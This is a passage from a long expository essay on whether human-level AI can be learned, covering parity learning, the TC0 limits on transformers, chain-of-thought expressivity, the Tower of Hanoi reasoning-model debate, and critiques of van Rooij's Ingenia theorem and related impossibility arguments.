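Checking every subset is slow, but a learner can instead solve a system of linear equations. Each position has an unknown that is 1 if the position belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives a linear equation in these 50 unknowns, with arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations together to remove unknowns, solves the system in roughly 50³ = 125,000 steps.

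Elimination fails if some labels are wrong, because each addition spreads the errors. If 10% of labels are wrong, the chance that 50 examples are all correct is about 0.5%, so a learner could still try several hundred batches to find one without errors. With 500 bits, and so 500 examples, the chance falls to about 10⁻²³. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) presents a faster method, but its running time for n bits still grows as 2 raised to a constant times n/log n. It was still the fastest known method in April 2026, according to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026).

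Most machine learning works differently from elimination. In Kearns's statistical query model, a learner never uses individual examples. It can only ask for averages, such as how often bit 7 matches the label, and each answer has a small error. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting* notes that nearly every class known to be efficiently learnable can be learned this way, with the notable exception of parity, which is learned by elimination.

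Averages are almost useless for learning parity because a nearly correct guess does no better than any other wrong guess. If the hidden subset is {3, 17, 41}, for example, the guess {3, 17, 40} matches the label exactly half the time. The learner therefore has to test subsets more or less one by one. For a hidden subset of k positions among n, this takes on the order of nᵏ queries, and the number grows exponentially with n when k is a fixed share of n.

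Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, adjusts the weights according to the average effect of small changes on the error, so it faces much the same limit. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested how close it comes to that limit. The paper trained 15 network setups on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits (n) with hidden subsets of two to four positions (k). With a suitable learning rate, every combination succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its random trials. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, as the theory predicts.

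In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. No run succeeded early, as some would have if gradient descent were searching blindly. Barak's team showed that each step pushes the weights on the relevant bits slightly harder, and that this advantage builds up long before the error falls. So gradient descent does about as well as any method based on averages can. With 50 positions, nᵏ is only 125,000 when three are relevant, but the search is infeasible when 25 are.

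### Showing the working

The same rule becomes easy to learn if the training examples include intermediate results. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes one way to arrange them, as a tree in which each new value is the parity of two earlier ones. With 25 hidden positions, reaching the answer takes 24 steps. At each step the learner has at most 73 earlier values, and therefore at most 2,628 pairs to consider. It can identify the right pair because that pair's parity always matches the next value, while a wrong pair's parity matches half the time. This takes at most about 63,000 queries in total, whereas learning from final answers alone meant searching 1.3 × 10¹⁴ subsets.

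Several theorems confirm that networks can exploit this. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) considers hidden subsets that contain half of the bits. With intermediate labels, a simple network that reads and writes sequences learns the rule in a polynomial number of updates. Without them, its error stays close to 50% unless the number of updates is exponential. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if it sees the correct intermediate values throughout. Even when it must generate those values itself, it learns efficiently if it can check them for consistency.

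Intermediate steps also help a learner handle noise and learn from less data. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* shows that noisy parity becomes tractable when the learner sees the reasoning as well as the answers, even if the reasoning contains some errors. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves that when a learner sees every step, the number of examples required need not grow with the length of the reasoning.

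Two results from 2026 relax the requirement to write out every step. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses training in stages, during which the model learns to do without the written steps. The final network computes the parity within its layers, a task it could not have learned efficiently from answers alone. (The next section discusses how much a network can compute without written steps.) In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the model forms its own intermediate values, whose content nobody specifies. Its training starts with the parity of a few bits and adds one bit at a time, so the sequence of easier problems replaces the worked steps. In experiments, this method did substantially better than training on the same sequence of problems without the intermediate values.

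Worked examples need not make up much of the training data. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies training data in which most sequences give only the bits and their parity, and a small share include the steps. A model trained on this mixture usually answers at once, and these answers are right half the time. Occasionally it writes out the steps first, which makes it nearly always right. Suppose that 5% of its answers include steps, and that each round of reinforcement learning keeps only the correct answers and trains on those. The odds of an answer with steps then double every round, and after ten rounds about 98% of answers include them. If the original data had contained no worked steps, reinforcement learning would have had no such answers to make more common.

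### Which tasks still meet the conditions?

Real training departs from the assumptions behind these bounds in several ways. The data have structure, so the worst distribution for a VC bound rarely arises. The statistical-query bounds for parity assume that the learner sees only final answers, whereas textbooks, code and proofs show many intermediate steps. A model that can run programs could also solve noise-free parity by writing a short Gaussian elimination program, even if gradient descent would do poorly on the same examples.

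Learning is also easier when the learner can choose its inputs. It can set one bit to 1 and the rest to 0, and the label then shows whether that position belongs to the hidden subset. Fifty such queries identify the whole subset. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the learner can correct for this by repeating each query a few dozen times and taking the majority label. Scientists do something similar when they vary one factor at a time.

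The cryptographic bounds are much more robust. They cover every efficient method, including any program that a model might write, and Angluin and Kharitonov showed that letting the learner ask questions doesn't remove the difficulty. Good modern ciphers are designed to meet the conditions of these bounds, so they should resist a learned general intelligence as they resist people.

Unsolved scientific problems fall between ciphers and ordinary skills. Written working helps a model learn what people already know how to do, but nobody has yet worked out the intermediate steps for these problems. Some of them may resemble parity. Suppose that the risk of a disease depends on five of about 20,000 genes, but no smaller group of those five correlates with it. There are about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ groups of five to test against noisy medical records, and there is no known fast way to find the right one. Changing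 one gene at a time in laboratory animals would identify all five after at most 20,000 changes, if the disease works the same way in the animals. It is unclear how many natural problems are like this, because the ones researchers have solved so far are presumably those where partial answers gave some signal.

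## What can a trained network compute, and do extra steps lift the limit?

A network can learn only what some setting of its weights would let it compute, so its architecture imposes limits that neither more data nor better training can lift. Theorists have worked out these limits quite precisely for transformers. They are strict for a model that must answer at once and much looser for one that writes out intermediate steps.

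### One pass through a fixed number of layers

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the numbers at every position in the text in parallel, using information from other positions, and the last layer yields one output token. A longer prompt adds arithmetic to each layer but no new layers, so the longest possible chain of dependent operations barely grows.

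Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups n times. Following the ball takes n steps, each dependent on the one before. Helpers working in parallel would be faster. In the first round, one works out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, another does the same for swaps 3 and 4, and so on. Each later round combines the previous results in pairs, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds. But every doubling of n adds a round, while a trained network's number of layers stays the same.

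*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) formalizes this intuition by proving that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. The proof assumes that each number inside the network has a length in bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. That is enough to identify any position in the input (20 bits suffice for a million tokens) but not to store the whole input in one number.

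A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input size and the longest path from input to output does not grow. In the version Merrill and Sabharwal use, a program with very little memory must also be able to lay out the circuit for any given input size. Despite their fixed depth, these circuits can multiply and divide whole numbers and sort lists.

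The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. Attention has to average many numbers, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that this is the step that requires threshold gates. Each layer becomes a circuit of fixed depth, so a network with a fixed number of layers does too.

The TC⁰ limit does not depend much on the assumed precision. With a constant number of bits of precision, a transformer drops to a weaker class, AC⁰, whose circuits have only "and", "or" and "not" gates and provably cannot tell whether most of their inputs are 1. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the TC⁰ limit still holds at precision far beyond anything practical.

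### The unproved separation

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in P, but nobody has proved that P contains anything more. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open in August 2026. AI systems have since proved several lower bounds that theorists had thought far off, including one that fixes the exponent of matrix multiplication at 9/4. But none of the bounds reported in Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) separates TC⁰ from P. The stronger conclusions about transformers assume that the two classes differ.

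A maintenance manual might contain facts ("the valve is open") and many rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Someone might ask whether a certain fault follows from them. An ordinary program can answer by applying the rules until nothing new appears. This problem, Horn satisfiability, is P-complete, which means that every problem in P translates into it by a very simple procedure. So if TC⁰ ≠ P, no transformer can answer all such questions in one pass, whatever its weights.

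Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their negative results apply to exact answers on large enough inputs, and how large depends on the problem. If each round of combining swaps took five layers, a network with 100 layers could follow the ball through about a million swaps, so the limit on that task matters little in practice. No comparable shortcut is known for chains of rules, so a single pass may fail on much shorter chains.

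The researchers also suggest that the limit arises because a transformer handles all positions at once, which is also what lets developers train it on many chips in parallel. They expect any other equally parallel design to have similar limits. But they note that their theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output, which is how people normally use language models.

### Writing down intermediate results

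A language model adds each token it produces to its input before producing the next. Researchers call the text it writes before its answer a chain of thought. This makes the cups problem easy, because the model can write down the ball's position after each swap and work out each new position from only the previous one and the next swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t intermediate tokens, and TIME(t) for those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in t steps. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors,

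TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left side means that each step of the machine costs one written token. On the right, the squares appear because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. What a model can express therefore depends on how the number of tokens grows:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can express |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems solvable with about log n bits of memory |
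| About n | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| About n² | Whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

To prove the left side, the researchers built a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, which moves a head along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer has no tape, so each token records what the machine wrote and which way the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all the moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and retrieves what the machine wrote then.

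Attention computes averages rather than sums, so a head at position 3 is represented as 3/10 after ten steps but as 3/20 after twenty. The transformer can correct for this by also computing 1/10 and 1/20. It then rescales the vectors (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) to the same length, which makes them identical. Transformers already contain an operation that does this kind of rescaling.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a related theorem for circuits. A transformer of fixed depth, even one that stores each number in a constant number of bits, can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens.

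All of these theorems are about which functions a network can express. An upper limit such as TC⁰ applies to every setting of the weights, including those found by training. A positive result shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. For example, a single pass can compute parity, but gradient descent cannot feasibly learn large cases from final answers alone. The 2023 construction also relies on idealised attention and a slightly modified rescaling step. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that partly removes the need for such assumptions, showing that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can imitate any Turing machine if they can write without limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta still consider the link between such theorems and real trained models a central challenge for the field.

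### More depth, more workspace and outside memory

Written steps are slow because the model must finish each token before starting the next. Researchers have therefore studied two ways to add computation while keeping the work parallel. Padding appends blank tokens to the prompt, which gives the network more positions to calculate in. Looping runs the same layers again on their own output, which makes the network deeper.

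Padding alone does not take transformers beyond TC⁰, but *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) reports that adding loops does. If the number of loops may grow as some fixed power of log n, padded transformers can express exactly the class NC, the problems that many processors can solve quickly in parallel. The cups problem needs only about log n loops. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that similar results hold across different types of attention and network widths, and the November 2026 survey *Looped Transformers* also identifies growing depth as what matters.

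Chains of rules are probably not in NC, so a few loops would not be enough for them. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can do whatever deterministic written reasoning can if they loop as many times as they would otherwise write tokens. Long chains of dependent steps take a long time whether the model loops or writes tokens.

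Memory is a separate constraint. The theorems assume a transformer can look back over any amount of text, but real models have a maximum length, called the context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. A computation that needs to remember more must store the rest elsewhere. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a transformer with external memory can simulate a Turing machine, and an agent that saves notes to files has this kind of memory.

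### Does a task that needs more computation force an error?

In *Hallucination Stations* (July 2025), Sikka and Sikka argued that language models must fail on many ordinary tasks because each pass performs a fixed amount of computation. A model performs about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, regardless of its content, where d is the number of values that represent each token. A small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the task was to explain renewable energy or solve an equation. The paper's theorem states that if a prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, with n smaller than N, a model or an agent built on it "will unavoidably hallucinate". Sikka and Sikka add that one agent cannot reliably check another's work on such tasks.

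The time hierarchy theorem, which the proof cites, implies that a fixed amount of computation cannot complete a task that needs more. But this limit applies to producing one token, and a response may contain thousands. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that a transformer that writes enough tokens can express a solution to any task that takes n³ or even n¹⁰ steps on an input of length n.

The examples also treat the number of steps one method takes as the number the task requires. One task is to count the strings of length k that a set of n tokens can form. Listing them takes exponential time, but the answer is nᵏ. Another is matrix multiplication, where the usual method takes n³ steps. Two 100 × 100 matrices fill at least 20,000 tokens of the prompt, so by the paper's formula a single pass performs 400 million × d operations, while the usual method needs only one million multiplications.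 The paper counts about 10¹⁷ routes to compare when checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, but a method from 1962 needs only about 400 million steps.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models overcome the limit. Their first reason is that each step still performs the same bounded amount of computation. But simulating a Turing machine breaks every polynomial-time task into steps small enough for one pass. Their second reason, that token budgets are far smaller than many tasks require, is sound, but it concerns money and time, and budgets can grow. They also grant that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and they suggest composite systems as a remedy. An agent that keeps notes and runs programs is a composite system, so little of the theorem's claim about agents still holds.

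### Apple's puzzles

Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment by Apple researchers as evidence for a limit on reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

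The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying pairs of actors and agents across a river. The researchers compared reasoning models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer directly. They took 25 samples at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. The direct versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored close to zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt did not help.

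In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected to the scoring. The river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the models scored zero for not solving them. At about 10 tokens a move, 64,000 tokens can hold the full list of moves for only about 12 disks. Some models also deliberately cut their lists short, with a note that the pattern continues. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models were highly accurate on 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that this test was small.

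Apple's team revised the paper, dropping the unsolvable river puzzles and towers of more than 12 disks, but the main finding held. Solving a tower of eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so length alone cannot explain the failures, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. The models also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggests that the models themselves end their output early, but that does not explain wrong moves near the start.

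The failures still do not look like an architectural limit. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule and the current position, so a single pass has very little to compute. The models did worse on 11 river crossings than on a hundred disk moves, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of larger river puzzles, which would be a gap in training. They also say that a puzzle's difficulty for these models need not match its computational complexity.

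### Small errors over many steps

A small, steady error rate per move can produce much of a sudden collapse in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of towers with eight disks. If it erred at random about once in 150 moves, it would solve 43% of towers with seven disks, 18% with eight, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. The real errors were less regular than this calculation assumes. Claude, for example, went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10.

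To have an even chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, a solver can average at most one error in about 1,500 moves with ten disks and one in 1.5 million with twenty. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split the 20-disk puzzle into single moves, had separate calls to a language model vote on each, and completed all of the more than one million moves correctly. Voting works because independent errors rarely coincide. If each call is wrong 1% of the time, a majority of nine is wrong about once in 80 million votes, which gives about a 99% chance of solving the whole puzzle. The method needs a task that someone has already divided into small steps, and it fails if the calls tend to make the same mistake.

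A model that can run code can instead write a short program that prints the million moves in seconds. Shojaee and colleagues ruled this out because they wanted to test the model's own reasoning. That restriction is reasonable for their purpose, but whether a learned system can match people at a task is a different question, since people use paper and computers too. Current software agents use such tools throughout their work.

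The TC⁰ limit therefore applies to a single pass. A system that can write, store notes, call programs and keep running can in principle carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, within its limits on time and memory and as long as it makes few enough uncorrected errors. Problems that are intractable for every computer remain intractable for it. For example, solving the Tower of Hanoi with 64 disks takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves. A machine that printed a billion moves a second would need 585 years to list them, regardless of how it had learned the rule.

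## Has it been proved that human-level AI cannot be learned?

If human thinking is a form of computation, some program has human abilities, and a machine with enough time and memory could run it. Training would still have to find that program. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that no feasible method can. It claims to prove formally that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and infers that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", a system that looks human but isn't close to being so.

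### An engineer with perfect data

The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. Both are strings of bits, and n is the length of s. The engineer can draw records from a distribution D, which represents what people do in different situations. For each situation s, a subset B_s of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like.

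In the problem the paper calls AI-by-Learning, the engineer receives a size limit K and a way to sample from D, and must find a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score of a program that picks behaviours at random. If 20 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, the score is 2%. The margin ε(n) only has to be non-negligible, so it can shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n, a program that acted like a person 2.1% of the time would pass. The engineer only has to find such a program with some non-negligible probability δ(n).

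The other conditions are just as generous. The data contain no errors or sampling bias, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The paper also assumes that a suitable program exists and may run fast. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that real developers, who work with messy text from the internet, must face a task at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's.

### A perfect rule or none

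The difficulty comes from a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each input x is a string of n bits and the correct answer y is a single bit. The solver can sample pairs (x, y), knows a number k, and has a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k always gives the right answer.
2. No program of size at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

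With n = 1,000 and c = 1/2, the margin in case 2 is about one in three billion, so even the best program of the permitted size does barely better than guessing. The solver must determine which case holds.

The two cases are very different, but they are hard to tell apart because data that follow a perfect rule can look like noise, as encrypted messages do, and there are too many programs to try them all. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. Most researchers assume that no fast method exists for such a problem, even one that uses randomness and occasionally errs. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Van Rooij and colleagues, who need Perfect-vs-Chance only for their proof, describe it as somewhat unnatural, with no special connection to human cognition.

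### From a learner to a contradiction

Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning. The proof uses M to build a fast solver for Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each input x as a situation and its answer y as the only human-like behaviour. There are two possible behaviours, 0 and 1, so chance is 1/2. Set K equal to k.
2. Run M on samples from the Perfect-vs-Chance distribution to get a program of at most k bits.
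3. Test this program on fresh samples.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the most accurate program.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "case 1". Otherwise, answer "case 2".

In case 1, a perfect program exists, so M will find a program that beats chance if it has enough attempts. In case 2, whatever M returns has at most k bits, so it cannot do noticeably better than guessing. The solver is therefore right in both cases, with high probability.

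It is also fast, because the number of runs and test samples it needs grows only polynomially with n. If n is 1,000 and both ε(n) and δ(n) are 1/n, then 5,000 runs leave less than a 1% chance that M fails every time, and 30 million test samples per program are enough to tell 50.1% accuracy from 50%. A fast M would therefore give a fast solver for an NP-hard problem. On the standard assumption that no such solver exists, no fast M exists either. The paper calls this the Ingenia Theorem.

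### One symbol, two distributions

The reduction is mathematically valid, but it concerns a different problem from the one the paper was meant to address. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D represents human behaviour in the informal definition, but the first step of the reduction replaces this with whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on that distribution, in which case there is no contradiction.

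The proof works if M must succeed on every distribution that a fast program can sample from, and the paper's appendix does require M to learn "regardless of the distribution". But AI-by-Learning is then the problem of learning any efficiently computable rule from examples, which theorists have known since the 1980s to be intractable under standard assumptions. The decryption rules in "How much data and computation must a learner use?" are an example of rules that are hard to learn. *Computational Brain & Behavior* published the original paper and, in 2026, Guerzhoy's critique.

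Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet. The proof does not depend on what D represents, so the same steps would "prove" that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable. Yet a convolutional network learned to do it in 2012. The substitution is natural because people supplied the labels, so each photograph is a situation and each label is a human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues also extend their conclusion to perception, along with language and reasoning.

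They could object that ImageNet is a finite collection, while tractability concerns growth with n. Guerzhoy's second example avoids this difficulty. The task is to learn whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, and it can be defined for images of any size. A learner that considers only the 256 possible whole-number thresholds needs about 1,000 examples for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, by the PAC formula, and very little computation. The proof would imply that this task is intractable too.

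The same confusion undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty real developers face. The paper makes Dr. Ingenia's task easier than theirs in several ways, but it also replaces human behaviour with the hardest distribution available. Nobody has shown that the resulting task is easier overall than the real one.

The low standard for success is also a problem, because if the theorem applied to human behaviour, no feasible method could predict that behaviour even slightly better than chance, yet language models routinely do. Lotfi and colleagues proved bounds for LLaMA2 that confirm this for contexts like those in its training data. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in simple situations (small n), and cite rigorous tests in which AI systems behave quite unlike people. But those tests do not support the theorem, because a system can make many mistakes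 that people would not and still beat chance.

The paper's claim that larger situations will take an "astronomical" amount of resources also doesn't follow from NP-hardness. Under the usual assumptions, NP-hardness rules out polynomial growth, but not growth only slightly faster than polynomial. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 showed that an NP-complete problem can be solved in much less than fully exponential time.

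### What would a repaired proof need?

A valid proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. The paper requires only that a fast program can sample from D. This restriction is very weak, since a program that prints random strings meets it. Human behaviour has far more structure, and a record of chess games, for instance, has to reflect the rules of chess. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and van Rooij's public comments imply that the restriction is significant. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply.

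NP-hardness may also be the wrong concept to apply, because it describes a family of instances and human behaviour is closer to a single one. Guerzhoy compares the argument to calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability in general is NP-complete, when the formula might have only two variables per clause, which makes it easy. The paper grants that a human-like program exists, so a "learner" that always printed that program would succeed. This one distribution therefore can't be NP-hard to learn, even though nobody knows how to write that learner. Repairing the argument would require defining a family of human-like distributions and showing that the hard cases include ours.

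Another approach is to look for hard parts within human behaviour. People can follow almost any algorithm, so the data might include the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that no one can feasibly recover it from the output. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps, because people have little working memory and would do such a calculation on paper. If the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity. Without those steps, the task may be hard but uninteresting. The extreme case is a one-time pad, a cipher with a random secret key as long as the message, whose output no person could predict either. If the training data include code for the algorithm, a learner can use that instead of inferring the rule from its outputs.

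The proof would also have to cover learners whose inductive bias suits human tasks. Convolutional networks learned to classify photographs partly because their design suits images. Perhaps nobody will ever find an equally good bias for general intelligence, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof that finding one is impossible.

The size limit is a smaller gap. The reduction works because M must return a program of at most k bits, and case 2 places no limit on what larger programs can do. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover a learner that may return a larger program, and developers usually train networks much larger than the smallest one that would work.

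### Possible in principle

Part of the sceptics' case doesn't depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues object to the inference that because thinking is computation, engineers will soon reproduce it, and they quote Jerry Fodor's remark that "flying pigs are also possible in principle". They are right, because a program with human abilities may exist and still be as infeasible to learn by training as the decryption rule of a good cipher.

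They add that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must have a tractable procedure that provably finds it. This is fair if "inevitable" means certain, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But forecasting that AGI is likely requires only evidence, such as trends in what AI systems can do. Without a valid theorem on either side, the question is empirical.

The paper also argues that developers cannot avoid the difficulty by building human abilities one at a time. If they could build each part tractably and combine the parts tractably, they would have a tractable way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out. This reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends on the theorem being true of human behaviour.

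In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest's *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* warned psychologists about treating AI systems as minds. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", even with astronomical resources. This goes further than the claim in the 2024 paper, which was about the next few decades. A hardness theorem couldn't support "never" even if it did apply to human behaviour, because any computable problem of a fixed size can be solved with enough time and memory.

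Guest also argues in the same release that predicting behaviour is not explaining it. People used tide tables long before they knew what caused the tides. This is a good reason for psychologists not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, but it has no bearing on what the model can do.

### Evolution as a counterexample

Evolution, a physical process with finite resources, produced human intelligence. The online essay *10 quick takes about AGI* infers that the difficulty of finding algorithms for abstract reasoning is "upper bounded by evolution", which found algorithms that fit in a brain running on about 10 watts.

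Evolution could not have found human intelligence by blind search without extraordinary luck. Suppose that 10⁴⁰ organisms have ever lived. If each had tried a random design, we would expect them to find one that takes about 133 bits to specify, since 2¹³³ is about 10⁴⁰. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits. Most of them have little to do with intelligence, and many other genomes would have worked as well, but even 1,000 essential bits would have been far out of reach. So unless evolution was that lucky, there was a path of small improvements, each useful enough to spread. Such a path would make it more plausible that training can find one too.

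*Computation complexity of AGI design*, another online essay, argues that evolution produced general intelligence by luck. It conjectures that programs for general intelligence have a high Levin-Kolmogorov complexity, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that takes account of running time as well as length. Creating one from scratch would then be intractable, and evolution's chance of success on any given planet would be tiny. In an infinite universe, evolution would still succeed infinitely many times, and observers like us would exist only where it had. On this view, our existence is no evidence that producing us was easy. The argument needs something like an infinite universe, because repeating Earth's history on 10²² planets would add only about 73 bits to the 133.

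Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in an event that unlikely. The timing of humans' arrival also gives some indirect evidence about luck. If intelligence required k very unlikely steps, on the rare planets where all of them happened, the last would come on average a fraction k/(k + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another billion, so people arrived about four-fifths of the way through, as one would expect with four such steps. *Computation complexity of AGI design* also finds the timing consistent with luck, assuming that human intelligence combines two modules, one of them easy to find. However, the unlikely steps could have been the origin of life or of complex cells, long before there were any brains.

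Crows and octopuses evolved impressive problem-solving abilities separately from our ancestors, which is evidence that intelligence did not evolve by luck. A selection effect doesn't explain these abilities, because human observers could have existed without clever crows and octopuses. Much of the evolution of intelligence therefore looks repeatable, although only one lineage went on to develop science.

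Even if evolution did not depend on luck, it may have required vast resources. It tested huge numbers of animals in real environments over hundreds of millions of years, which no developer could copy. But developers can select for intelligence directly, while evolution selected for surviving offspring, and they can train on what people have already written. Evolution shows that human-level intelligence can be produced with finite resources, but not that anyone has enough resources to do it.

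Children are a closer match to AI-by-Learning, since they learn partly by observing what other people do. They reach human-level intelligence in about 20 years, with far less data than a language model. A sceptic can rightly reply that evolution had already designed the child's brain. But this implies that learning is feasible with the right inductive bias, which developers would still have to find.

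### Self-reference and complex systems

In 2025, Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan proved a different kind of limit, which is that if an AI system is both accurate and trusted, there are problems that a person can easily and provably solve but the system cannot. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. The result is in the tradition of Gödel's theorems and Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

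A simple version of the argument uses a program P that asks the system whether P will run forever. P stops if the system answers yes and runs forever otherwise. Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so an accurate system must decline to answer, and P runs forever. A person who trusts the system can work this out and say that P runs forever, but the system can't say so, because P would then stop, making the answer false.

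The theorem rules out a system that matches people on every problem and is never wrong. That is a much stricter standard than performing most cognitive tasks as well as people do. In the simple version, the problem the system fails to solve is a question about its own answer, and a second AI that assumed the first was never wrong could solve it. People have similar limits. If Maria never says anything false, she can't say "Maria will never say this sentence", although it is true and anyone else can say it. The result matters more to someone who hopes to guarantee that a general AI never errs than to someone asking whether human-level AI can be learned.

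Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued since 2022 that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, a complex system that keeps changing and responds to its surroundings. In their view, no one can model such a system accurately enough to run it on a computer, so no computer can equal human intelligence.

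Even if nobody can model a brain, the conclusion follows only if a machine must reproduce the brain to match what it does. Chess programs beat every human player without simulating a brain. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued on similar grounds that no machine could master the variety of human dialogue, yet chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject. By late 2026 AI systems could also complete week-long software tasks and had proved the lower bound for the permanent. None of these systems contains a model of a brain. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can excel at narrow tasks, and could say that software and mathematics are narrow because their answers are easy to check. Models did poorly at tasks that call for judgement in METR's November tests, which fits that reply. But the reply needs evidence about tasks that call for judgement, because the complexity of the brain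 was just as much a reason to expect machines to fail at conversation.

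## Where are the hard instances, and what does random satisfiability show?

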